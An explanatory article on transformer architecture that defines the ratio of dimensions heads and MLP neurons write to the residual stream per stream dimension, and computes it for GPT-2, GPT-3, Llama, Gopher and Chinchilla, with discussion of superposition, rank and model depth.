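# How many dimensions write to the residual stream for each dimension it has: the ratio across published transformer models

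## The residual stream and the components that write to it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, the network keeps one vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector, computes something, and adds the result back to it. The vector's length, or number of dimensions, stays fixed through the whole model and ranges from hundreds in small models to more than ten thousand in the largest. The outputs that components add to it have tens to thousands of times as many dimensions in total, and the exact multiple depends on a few design choices that developers usually publish.

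The imbalance drew attention in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internals to work out what it computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) considered a 50-layer transformer whose layers each have four times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway up, 25 layers have already written to the stream, so the neurons below outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1, and about as many neurons above read from it. They expected space in the stream to be "in very high demand". Attention heads also write to the stream, and like MLP neurons they do so by adding their outputs to it.

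### A running sum

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers: a single stack of layers processes the text, and each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. That vector is the initial state of the token's residual stream. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector for the token's position.

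The stream then passes through the layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

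The state after a layer is the state before it plus the attention output and the MLP output. The MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has written to it, so it can use the information attention has just added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything earlier components have added. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

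Addition also requires the width to stay constant, since only vectors of the same length can be added. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, therefore gave the embeddings and the output of every block the same width, 512, and named it d_model. GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers use heavily, has a d_model of 768.

A dimension of the stream is best understood as room for one independent direction. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model does. It therefore makes little sense to ask what dimension 300 is for, although the stream has a definite number of dimensions.

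Transformers also normalise their vectors, rescaling them to a standard size to keep training stable, but this doesn't change the number of dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition. Modern models normalise before each block, so each component reads a rescaled copy and the running sum is unchanged.

### What an attention head adds

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head has its own learned matrices, and each works at a smaller width than the stream, d_head, which is often 64 or 128. For a given token, a head does the following:

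1. It multiplies the token's stream vector by one matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream vectors of that token and all earlier ones by another matrix to get their keys. The dot product of the query with each key, after scaling, gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern.
2. It multiplies each of those stream vectors by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get value vectors of width d_head.
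3. It mixes the value vectors in the proportions that the attention pattern sets. The mixture is the head's result vector, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and it too has width d_head.
4. It multiplies the result vector by an output matrix, $W_O$, which stretches it to width d_model, and adds the product to the stream.

Suppose a head at the word "it" gives a weight of 0.9 to an earlier "cat" and spreads the remaining 0.1 over other words. The head's result vector is then mostly the value vector of "cat", and the stream at "it" gains some information about the cat.

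The size of a head's result vector determines how many writing dimensions the head contributes. A head in GPT-2 small adds 768 numbers to the stream, but it computes all of them from a result vector of 64 numbers. Its output stays within the same 64-dimensional subspace of the stream whatever the text, so the head contributes 64 writing dimensions, not 768.

Textbooks and software usually describe the last step differently. In the original account by Vaswani and colleagues, the block stacks the result vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix, which makes the block look like one writer. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions agree. If one cuts the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block for each head, then each block meets only its own head's result vector:

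$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots & W_O^{H} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \\ r^{H} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

The original transformer stacks the outputs of its eight heads, each 64 numbers long, into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by a 512-by-512 output matrix. This matrix splits into eight blocks of 64 columns, one for each head. Software multiplies by the whole matrix at once because one large multiplication runs faster than eight small ones, but the result is the same as adding up what each head would write separately.

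Each attention block adds the length of its stack, the number of heads times d_head, to the count of writing dimensions. In the original design, this length equals d_model. Vaswani and colleagues set the head width by dividing 512 by eight, which kept the computation for eight heads close to that for one full-width head. The mathematics doesn't require the two to be equal, and in some later models they differ. Many later models also share keys and values among several heads, but each head still produces its own result vector, so sharing doesn't change the count.

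### What an MLP neuron adds

The MLP block has a hidden layer of neurons, usually wider than the stream. Each neuron has a read direction and a write direction, both of them vectors of width d_model. It takes the dot product of the stream with its read direction, which measures how strongly the stream points that way. It passes this number through a nonlinear function. In the original transformer the function was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out, the neuron's activation, scales the write direction, and the neuron adds the scaled vector to the stream. The whole block is the sum of these contributions:

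$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{u} g\big(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u}\big)\, w_{\text{out},u}$$

Here $g$ is the nonlinear function and $u$ indexes the neurons. Each neuron can move the stream by different amounts along a fixed write direction, and backwards with some functions, so it supplies one writing dimension. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have a second read direction but still only one write direction.

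The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer would change the model. This gives neurons an identity that the stream's dimensions lack. Ferrando and colleagues therefore use "neuron" only for values that have passed through such a function, and call the entries of any other vector "units" or "dimensions".

Vaswani and colleagues gave each MLP block 2,048 neurons, four for each of the stream's 512 dimensions, and this ratio became a common choice. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another in a 512-dimensional space, so the write directions of even a single MLP block must overlap.

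### The only channel between layers

A neuron in layer 3 can affect a neuron in layer 9 only by changing the residual stream, and that change may reach the second neuron directly or through components in between. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel across both layers and token positions. Attention heads carry information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's.

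In one well-studied case, a head uses what an earlier head wrote to the stream. In a text that mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada", a head in an early layer writes into each token's stream some information about the previous token, so the stream at "Lovelace" holds a trace of "Ada". In a later layer, a second head, called an induction head, forms a query at the repeated "Ada" that matches this trace. It gives most of its attention to "Lovelace" and copies that word forward as the prediction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares the directions in which every head of GPT-2 small writes with the directions from which every later head reads. It reports that a single head in layer 4, which attends to the previous token, is the strongest writer into the keys of all five known induction heads.

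The same comparison is simpler for neurons, because each reads from one direction and writes to one. An early neuron has no direct effect on a later one if its write direction is perpendicular to the later neuron's read direction. The effect grows as the two directions get closer to lying on the same line. GPT-2 small contains about 620 million pairs of neurons in which one could write and the other read. Wang calculated that if the directions were random, about 14 pairs would have a cosine of 0.2 or more in absolute value, where 1 means perfect alignment. The trained model has 140,927. Most pairs are still about as aligned as chance would predict, and weights show only which connections are possible. But the activations of the most closely aligned pairs (0.5 or more) also tend to be correlated on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

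*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains how little follows from the stream often being described as linear. The stream is exactly the sum of what the components add, but what each component adds depends nonlinearly on what it reads. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, every later component reads an altered stream and may write something different, so the final state does not simply shift by that vector. The exact sum is enough for counting what writes to the stream, but not for predicting what happens when someone changes one of the components.

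### Superposition and the word "oversubscription"

Superposition means storing more signals than a space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Each signal then interferes with reading the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), small trained networks stored the extra signals despite this interference, provided that few were active at once.

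Most research on superposition counts features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Nobody knows how many features a real language model represents, so researchers estimate the number from its activations or weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a "packing degree", the number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover within a stated error. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines a "compression ratio", the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons, so five features in two neurons give 2.5. In contrast, the number of writing dimensions for each dimension of the stream depends only on the architecture, and anyone can calculate it from a model's configuration file before training.

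The ratio has no settled name. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "computational dimensions" outnumber those of the stream, and called vectors that play the stream's role "bottleneck activations". Others have named only the stream's width, which *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) calls "residual-stream bandwidth". Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, compare the stream to a memory bus, the shared line along which parts of a computer exchange data.

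The term "oversubscription" comes from network engineering, and no published paper appears to have applied it to the residual stream. In a data centre, many servers connect to one switch, which connects to the rest of the network through fewer uplinks. *Use of BGP for Routing in Large-Scale Data Centers* (Lapukhov, Premji and Mitchell, 2016) gives the oversubscription factor as N/M, where N is the number of links down to the servers and M is the number of uplinks. When the links differ in speed, the ratio compares their total capacity instead. For example, a switch with 48 links to servers at 1 gigabit per second and four uplinks at 10 gigabits per second has a ratio of 48 to 40, or 1.2 to 1.

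Data center engineers choose such ratios because full capacity costs more. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, reported typical values between 2.5 to 1 and 8 to 1. At 5 to 1, they explain, some traffic patterns leave each server with only 20% of its bandwidth. Other patterns cause no slowdown, since servers seldom all send at full speed to the far side of the network.

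In a transformer, the dimensions that heads and neurons write correspond to the server links and d_model corresponds to the uplinks, so the oversubscription ratio is the total number of dimensions written divided by d_model. The comparison fails in one respect, because an overloaded switch delays or drops some of its traffic, whereas the residual stream has no queue and adds every output to the sum immediately and at full size. Any harm from crowding is interference between overlapping directions.

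## What the ratio counts and what it leaves out

To work out the oversubscription ratio of a model, one starts with a single layer. Its head ratio, $a$, and its MLP expansion ratio, $m$, add up to the per-layer ratio, $r$:

$$a = \frac{n_{\text{heads}} \times d_{\text{head}}}{d_{\text{model}}}, \qquad m = \frac{n_{\text{neurons}}}{d_{\text{model}}}, \qquad r = a + m$$

Here $n_{\text{heads}}$ and $n_{\text{neurons}}$ are the numbers of heads and neurons in the layer. The cumulative ratio, $R$, which is the oversubscription ratio of the whole model, is the sum of the per-layer ratios:

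$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} r_\ell$$

If all $L$ layers have the same shape, as in most models, this is simply $L \times r$.

Both parts of $r$ can be calculated from the shapes of weight matrices. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) states that in the Llama models, the output matrix of an attention block has sides of length $n_{\text{heads}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ and $d_{\text{model}}$. Dividing the first by the second gives $a$. The output matrix of an MLP block has sides of length $n_{\text{neurons}}$ (the number of neurons) and $d_{\text{model}}$, and the same division gives $m$.

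The count is for one token's stream, so the ratio doesn't depend on the length of the text.

### GPT-2 small

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers and a d_model of 768, but they don't give the number of heads or neurons. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page lists 12 heads per layer and leaves the MLP width unset. According to Modular's *Step 01*, part of a GPT-2 programming tutorial, an unset width means four times d_model, or 3,072 neurons.

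Twelve heads of width 64 write 768 dimensions, which equals the width of the stream, so $a$ is 1. The 3,072 neurons write one dimension each, so $m$ is 4. One layer therefore writes 3,840 dimensions, and $r$ is 5. All 12 layers write 46,080 dimensions, so $R$ is 60. Heads account for 12 of the 60 and neurons for the other 48.

The first attention block writes exactly as many dimensions as the residual stream has, and the first MLP block raises the total to five times that number. Larger GPT-2 models have more layers, each with the same ratio.

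All writers count equally toward $R$, so a neuron that is almost always inactive adds as much as one that is active on every token, and a neuron that removes information adds as much as one that supplies it. Removal seems to be common. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared neurons' read and write directions in 12 language models. In the last layers of all 12, the median neuron's write direction pointed somewhat against one of its read directions, so these neurons tend to reduce what they detect. Such a neuron may free up room in the stream, but it still raises $R$.

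### The 50-layer example, with heads included

In the 50-layer example from Elhage and colleagues, the figure of 100 on each side of layer 25 is $25 \times 4$. It leaves out attention heads, although the paper's "computational dimensions" include those of head results. If the heads in each layer together write as many dimensions as the stream has, $a$ is 1 and $r$ is 5, so the first 25 layers write 125 dimensions for each dimension of the stream.

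Elhage and colleagues call a vector a bottleneck activation if it is smaller than the vectors it connects. The residual stream would meet this definition even if it connected only two neighbouring MLP blocks, because their hidden layers each have four times as many dimensions as the stream. But the stream also has to carry whatever any earlier block sends to any later one, so they considered it a much more extreme bottleneck than the factor of four suggests.

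The two sides are equal only at the midpoint. The table gives the numbers per stream dimension for other positions in the same 50-layer model.

| Position | Neurons in earlier layers | Neurons in later layers | All writing dimensions in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 5 | 20 | 180 | 25 |
| After layer 10 | 40 | 160 | 50 |
| After layer 25 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| After layer 40 | 160 | 40 | 200 |
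| After layer 50 | 200 | 0 | 250 |

The stream reaches the full $R$ of 250 only after the last layer, when only the unembedding matrix is left to read it. $R$ therefore overstates how crowded communication between layers can get. One alternative is to count the pairs of neurons that can communicate only through the stream at a given depth, by multiplying the number of neurons below that depth by the number above it. That product is largest at the midpoint. In GPT-2 small, about 340 million of the roughly 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers have one neuron in the first six layers and the other in the last six.

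### Counting what the layers read

A layer's read-side ratio is the number of dimensions it reads from the stream divided by d_model. An attention head reads d_head dimensions three times, once each for queries, keys and values. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the documentation for the interpretability library TransformerLens, lists each of these as one vector of width d_head per head. An ordinary MLP neuron reads one dimension.

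For GPT-2 small, the queries, keys and values take 768 dimensions each and the neurons take 3,072. That makes 5,376 dimensions, or $3 + 4 = 7$ for each dimension of the stream. Later tokens also use a token's keys and values, but the model computes them only once, so they count once.

In the 50-layer example, the 25 upper layers would read 175 dimensions for each dimension of the stream, while the 25 lower layers would write 125. The example gives 100 for both because it counts only neurons, each of which reads once and writes once.

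Gated neurons, with their second read direction, break this symmetry too. In the notation of Gerstner and Schütze, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ read from the normalised stream $x$, and $w_{\text{out}}$ writes. With the widely used SwiGLU design, the neuron adds this vector to the stream:

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The two dot products combine into a single number, so the neuron counts twice on the read side and once on the write side. Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose two reading vectors are close to perpendicular, so the second read often covers a different direction from the first. *Prox* (2026) reports that SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples.

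Meta's Llama 1 7B shows the effect. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) lists a d_model of 4,096, 32 layers and 32 heads for this model. It sets the number of neurons at two thirds of four times d_model, or about 10,923. Hugging Face's configuration code uses 11,008, the next multiple of 256, so the expansion ratio $m$ is 11,008 / 4,096, or 2.6875.

*Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) gives the layer structure of Llama 2 7B, which has the same shape. Two matrices each map the stream's 4,096 dimensions to 11,008, and a third maps 11,008 back to 4,096. The read-side ratio is therefore $3 + 2 \times 2.6875 = 8.375$.

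| Dimensions per layer, for each dimension of the stream | GPT-2 small | Llama 1 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by heads ($a$) | 1 | 1 |
| Written by neurons ($m$) | 4 | 2.6875 |
| **Written in total ($r$)** | **5** | **3.6875** |
| Read by heads | 3 | 3 |
| Read by neurons | 4 | 5.375 |
| **Read in total** | **7** | **8.375** |

Relative to the width of the residual stream, a Llama layer writes less than a GPT-2 layer but reads more, so either can look more oversubscribed depending on whether one counts writes or reads. Unless otherwise stated, "the ratio" here counts writes, because the outputs are added together in the stream.

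### Parameter count

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, most of which are entries in its weight matrices. They have an exact relation to the ratio. Each writing dimension comes with d_model weights, which set its direction in the stream, and so does each reading dimension. Leaving aside a few small terms, the number of weights in a layer is

$$(r + \text{read-side ratio}) \times d_{\text{model}}^2$$

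For GPT-2 small this is $12 \times 768^2$, or about 7.1 million weights per layer and 85 million across all 12 layers. The token and position tables bring the total to about 124 million. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million, but OpenAI says in a note in its code repository that the original counts were wrong. For Llama 1 7B, the same formula gives 6.48 billion weights in the layers. The two vocabulary tables bring the total to 6.74 billion, which matches the 6.7 billion that Touvron and colleagues list.

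A GPT-2 layer has about $12\,d_{\text{model}}^2$ parameters and a Llama layer has about $12.06\,d_{\text{model}}^2$, yet their per-layer ratios are 5 and 3.69. The parameter count combines the weights that read from the stream with those that write to it, so it doesn't show how a layer divides its weights between the two.

The ratio also leaves out width. Doubling d_model in GPT-2 small, along with the number of heads and neurons, would quadruple the number of parameters in the layers but leave $R$ at 60. *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts* (2026) describes a stripped-down GPT-2 with an embedding table, a separate output matrix and no layers. It has 77 million parameters, but its $R$ is zero.

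### Number of heads

The ratio depends on the number of heads times their width, so more heads don't necessarily raise it. GPT-2 small could have 6 heads of width 128 or 24 heads of width 32, and $a$ would be 1 in both cases. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied mostly had 12 heads of width 64, and one had 32 heads of width 128. In all of them the product equalled d_model, so $a$ was 1.

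The number and width of heads affect how much one head can move between tokens, which the ratio leaves out. A head in GPT-2 small reads a stream of 768 dimensions at an earlier token, but its value vector has only 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also class value vectors as bottleneck activations. They put the typical width of a head between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model, and $R$ does not reflect where in that range a model falls.

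### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can span. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) describes each attention head's write as low-rank relative to the stream and the MLP block's write as full-rank. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix has rank at most 64 and an MLP block's has rank at most 768, even though 3,072 neurons feed into it. The stream has d_model dimensions, so neither a single layer nor all 46,080 of the model's writing dimensions together can write in more than d_model independent directions.

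For example, suppose three neurons write to a stream of two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart. The ratio is 1.5 and the rank is 2. If all three neurons are equally active, their outputs cancel and the stream doesn't change. Each direction is a combination of the other two, so a later component that receives only the sum cannot always recover which neurons were active.

In an MLP block of GPT-2 small, at least $3{,}072 - 768 = 2{,}304$ independent combinations of activations would cancel in this way. An $R$ of 60 means that writing dimensions outnumber the independent directions available to them by at least 60 to 1. Whether the model uses the overlap to store more signals than the stream has dimensions can't be determined from $R$ alone, because it depends on what the neurons compute and how often they are active.

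### Vocabulary size at the output

The unembedding matrix also has a large ratio, between the number of tokens it scores and the width of the stream. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or 65 for each dimension of the stream. This is close to its $R$ of 60, but the two ratios are unrelated. Llama 1 7B, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has about 8 tokens per dimension and an $R$ of 118.

Researchers call the limit at the output the softmax bottleneck. A table of the model's scores, with a row for each text and a column for each token, can't have a rank higher than d_model, so the model can't produce every possible set of probabilities. Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that this limit is milder than it sounds, since two dimensions are in principle enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability.

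They argue that the greater harm comes during training. After each prediction, training computes a correction to the score of every token in the vocabulary and passes it back through the unembedding matrix to the layers below. The correction has one dimension per vocabulary token, but only d_model dimensions get through. In the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models they measured, 95–99% of the correction's norm was lost.

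In their main experiment, Godey and Artzi varied this bottleneck while keeping the number of writers fixed. They trained eight models with identical stacks of six layers and a d_model of 4,096, so $R$ was the same in all of them. They forced the final state through between 32 and 4,096 dimensions before it reached a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so the ratio at the output ranged from 1,536 down to 12. The most restricted model trained on about 11 billion tokens of text, and the least restricted one matched its final loss (prediction error) after only 700 million. The models ranged from 1.8 to 2.0 billion parameters, a difference Godey and Artzi judged far too small to explain the gap.

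A second experiment used an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol, so the model only has to learn to copy. With the stream fixed at 576 dimensions, training became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072, and none of the learning rates tried worked properly for the largest vocabularies. A model can therefore have a severe bottleneck at its output whatever its $R$, and evidence about the output bottleneck is not evidence about $R$, or vice versa.

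### The token embedding

The stream contains the token's embedding vector as well as what the layers write. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) writes the model's output as the sum of this vector and the outputs of the heads and MLP blocks. $R$ measures what the layers add, so it excludes the embedding.

Including the token embedding would change the ratio by an amount that depends on how the embedding is counted. It is a vector of d_model numbers, so the simplest choice is to treat it as one more full-width writer. This adds 1 to the ratio, taking GPT-2 small from 60 to 61. Counting GPT-2's position vector the same way would bring the ratio to 62.

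One could instead count each vocabulary entry as a separate write direction, like a neuron. The 50,257 entries would add 65.4 to the total, more than doubling it to 125.4. But this makes the stream look far more crowded than it is, because only one entry is active in a given token's stream, while many neurons can write to it at once.

Even adding 1 for the embedding may be too much. Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings of models with a large d_model were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which left most of the space for the layers. Whether to count the embedding matters most in shallow models. Counting it as one full-width writer would raise the ratio by 20%, from 5 to 6, for a single layer shaped like those of GPT-2 small, but by less than 2% for the full 12 layers.

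## How depth raises the total across the GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models

OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla differ enormously in size, but their layers have almost the same proportions. Every MLP block has four neurons for each dimension of the stream, so $m = 4$. In nearly every model, the heads of a layer together write exactly as many dimensions as the stream has, so $a = 1$. Each layer then adds 5 to the total:

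$$R = L \times (1 + 4) = 5L$$

The width cancels out, so only the number of layers matters.

The table applies this to the published configurations. Radford and colleagues list the four GPT-2 sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) lists eight sizes of GPT-3, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists both Gopher and Chinchilla. The parameter counts come from these papers, so the GPT-2 counts are the original ones, which OpenAI later corrected.

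| Model | Listed parameters | Layers ($L$) | d_model | d_model / $L$ | $a$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 768 | 64 | 1 | 60 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 1 | 120 |
| GPT-2 large | 762M | 36 | 1,280 | 36 | 1 | 180 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,542M | 48 | 1,600 | 33 | 1 | 240 |
| GPT-3 Small | 125M | 12 | 768 | 64 | 1 | 60 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 350M | 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 1 | 120 |
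| GPT-3 Large | 760M | 24 | 1,536 | 64 | 1 | 120 |
| GPT-3 XL | 1.3B | 24 | 2,048 | 85 | 1.5 | 132 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.7B | 32 | 2,560 | 80 | 1 | 160 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 1 | 160 |
| GPT-3 13B | 13B | 40 | 5,140 | 129 | 0.996 | 199.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175B | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 1 | 480 |
| Gopher | 280B | 80 | 16,384 | 205 | 1 | 400 |
| Chinchilla | 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 102 | 1 | 400 |

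A larger model doesn't always have a higher ratio. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and an $R$ of 240. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 has about eight times as many parameters but only 40 layers, so its $R$ is about 200. Gopher is larger than the largest GPT-3 but has a lower ratio, because its designers put more of its parameters into width.

Brown and colleagues also changed GPT-2's attention pattern for GPT-3, alternating ordinary attention layers with sparse ones, in which a head can attend only to certain nearby tokens. This limits which tokens a head reads from but doesn't change the width of its result vector, so the number of dimensions that write to the residual stream stays the same.

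Gopher and Chinchilla show most clearly that width has no effect on $R$. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. They halved d_model and the number of heads but kept all 80 layers, so both models have an $R$ of 400. If they had shrunk depth and width in proportion, Chinchilla would have had about 50 layers and an $R$ of about 250.

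Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on most tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better because it was trained on more text, which the ratio doesn't measure.

The smaller Gopher models in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) follow the same rule. Two of them have 12 layers and an $R$ of 60, although one has a d_model of 768 and 117 million parameters and the other has a d_model of 1,536 and 417 million parameters.

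### Two irregular rows in the GPT-3 table

Brown and colleagues give GPT-3 XL 24 heads of width 128. Together these heads would write 3,072 dimensions into a stream of 2,048, which makes $a$ 1.5 and $R$ 132. But one of the head figures is probably a misprint, because together they don't fit the listed parameter count of 1.3 billion. The layers and the embedding tables would hold about 1.52 billion parameters with $a$ at 1.5, but 1.32 billion with $a$ at 1. Sixteen heads of width 128 would give an $a$ of 1 and an $R$ of 120, the same $R$ as the other 24-layer models.

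The 13B row lists a d_model of 5,140, while its 40 heads of width 128 write 5,120 dimensions. The listed width may also be a misprint, since 5,120 would match the heads exactly. Both widths give roughly 13 billion parameters, so the parameter count doesn't show which is correct here. The choice barely affects the ratio, which is 199.8 with a width of 5,140 and 200 with 5,120.

### Why the ratio grows as the cube root of size

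In these models, the layers contain about $12 L d_{\text{model}}^2$ parameters. Suppose a developer makes larger and larger models of the same shape, always with $k$ stream dimensions per layer, so that $d_{\text{model}} = kL$. The number of parameters in the layers, $P$, is then

$$P \approx 12 L (kL)^2 = 12 k^2 L^3$$

Solving for $L$ and multiplying by 5 gives the ratio:

$$L \approx \left(\frac{P}{12k^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad R \approx 5\left(\frac{P}{12k^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

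For the largest GPT-3, $k$ is 128 and $P$ is about 175 billion. The formula gives 96.2 layers, close to the actual 96. A model of the same shape with a thousand times as many parameters would have about 960 layers and a d_model of about 123,000. Its $R$ would be 4,800, ten times GPT-3's.

For both Gopher and Chinchilla, the formula gives 82 layers instead of 80 because their listed parameter counts are higher than $12 L d_{\text{model}}^2$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the smaller models in the Chinchilla study also have higher reported counts than the standard formula gives, for example 163 million parameters instead of 152 million. One extra square matrix in each layer would account for the difference, since $13 L d_{\text{model}}^2$ comes to 279 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. The extra matrix probably comes from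 the way these models represent the distance between tokens, which in its original form needs an additional matrix to compute attention scores. Such a matrix writes nothing to the stream, so $R$ would still be 400.

The cube-root rule holds only if the shape stays constant, and developers have changed it between models. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the number of parameters in the layers grew 2,048-fold. At a constant shape, $R$ would have grown 12.7-fold, but it grew only eightfold because $k$ doubled from 64 to 128. In the GPT-2 family, the largest model has about 17 times as many parameters in its layers as the smallest, which would have raised $R$ 2.6-fold at a constant shape. $R$ instead rose fourfold because $k$ fell from 64 to 33.

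For a given number of parameters, $R$ is proportional to $k^{-2/3}$, so halving $k$, the number of stream dimensions per layer, raises $R$ by 59%.

### How developers chose the depth

Hardware considerably influenced the depth of these models. Brown and colleagues chose the exact shapes of the GPT-3 models to spread the work evenly across GPUs. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models slightly shallower than Levine and colleagues (2020) had recommended on theoretical grounds, because shallower models ran faster on their machines. Layers have to run one after another, whereas a chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel.

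Developers felt free to do this because a model's shape seemed to have little effect on its loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues varied depth and width together while holding the number of parameters in the layers nearly fixed. A model with 6 layers and a d_model of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a d_model of 1,600, the shape of GPT-2 XL. With the paper's standard layer proportions, $R$ is 30 for the first model and 240 for the second. The team also trained a model of similar size with 207 layers and a d_model of 768, whose $R$ is 1,035.

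An eightfold difference in the ratio therefore changed the loss by at most 3%. Making up a 3% difference would still take nearly 1.5 times as many parameters, because in the same paper loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. The experiment rules out a drastic effect of depth on models of this size, but not an effect large enough to matter to a developer.

Experiments of this kind also can't isolate the effect of $R$. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that widening a model at a fixed parameter count also removes layers. A model with a lower $R$ therefore has a wider stream but fewer steps of computation, and the two changes may partly offset each other.

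### Newer estimates of the best shape

Kaplan and colleagues found the best results at about 100 stream dimensions per layer, and many developers adopted that figure. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't be lazy* that the comparison was biased against deep models. The best learning rate and other training settings change with depth, so settings that suit a shallow model can work poorly for a deep one.

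The CompleteP method multiplies what each block adds to the stream by a factor proportional to $1/L$ and adjusts the training settings to match. A block in a model twice as deep therefore adds half as much. In the paper's tests, the best settings for a 2-layer model also worked at 128 layers. The scaling changes the size of the writes but not the number of dimensions they come from, so $R$ is unaffected.

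Dey and colleagues used the method to look for the best shape at three sizes, with four neurons per stream dimension throughout. The best models had these shapes:

| Parameters in the layers | Layers | d_model | d_model / $L$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 16 | 512 | 32 | 80 |
| 300M | 24 | 1,024 | 43 | 120 |
| 1.5B | 32 | 1,984 | 62 | 160 |

The best number of dimensions per layer increased with size, so $R$ only doubled while the parameters grew 30-fold. Under the cube-root rule, $R$ would have more than tripled.

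But loss changes very little near the optimum. At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP models with as few as 11.8 dimensions per layer stayed within 1% of the best loss. Such a model has about 96 layers and an $R$ of about 480, the same as the largest GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. With an older method that adjusts the training settings for width but not for depth, the minimum was 38.7 dimensions per layer, or an $R$ of roughly 220. Much of the extra loss at high ratios in earlier experiments may therefore have come from poorly chosen training settings.

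The deepest model tested at this size had 179 layers, a d_model of 832 and an $R$ of 895, more than five times the $R$ of the best 32-layer model. It did slightly worse, with a loss of 2.330 against 2.286 and an average score of 54.3% against 55.2% on six tests of reading and common sense.

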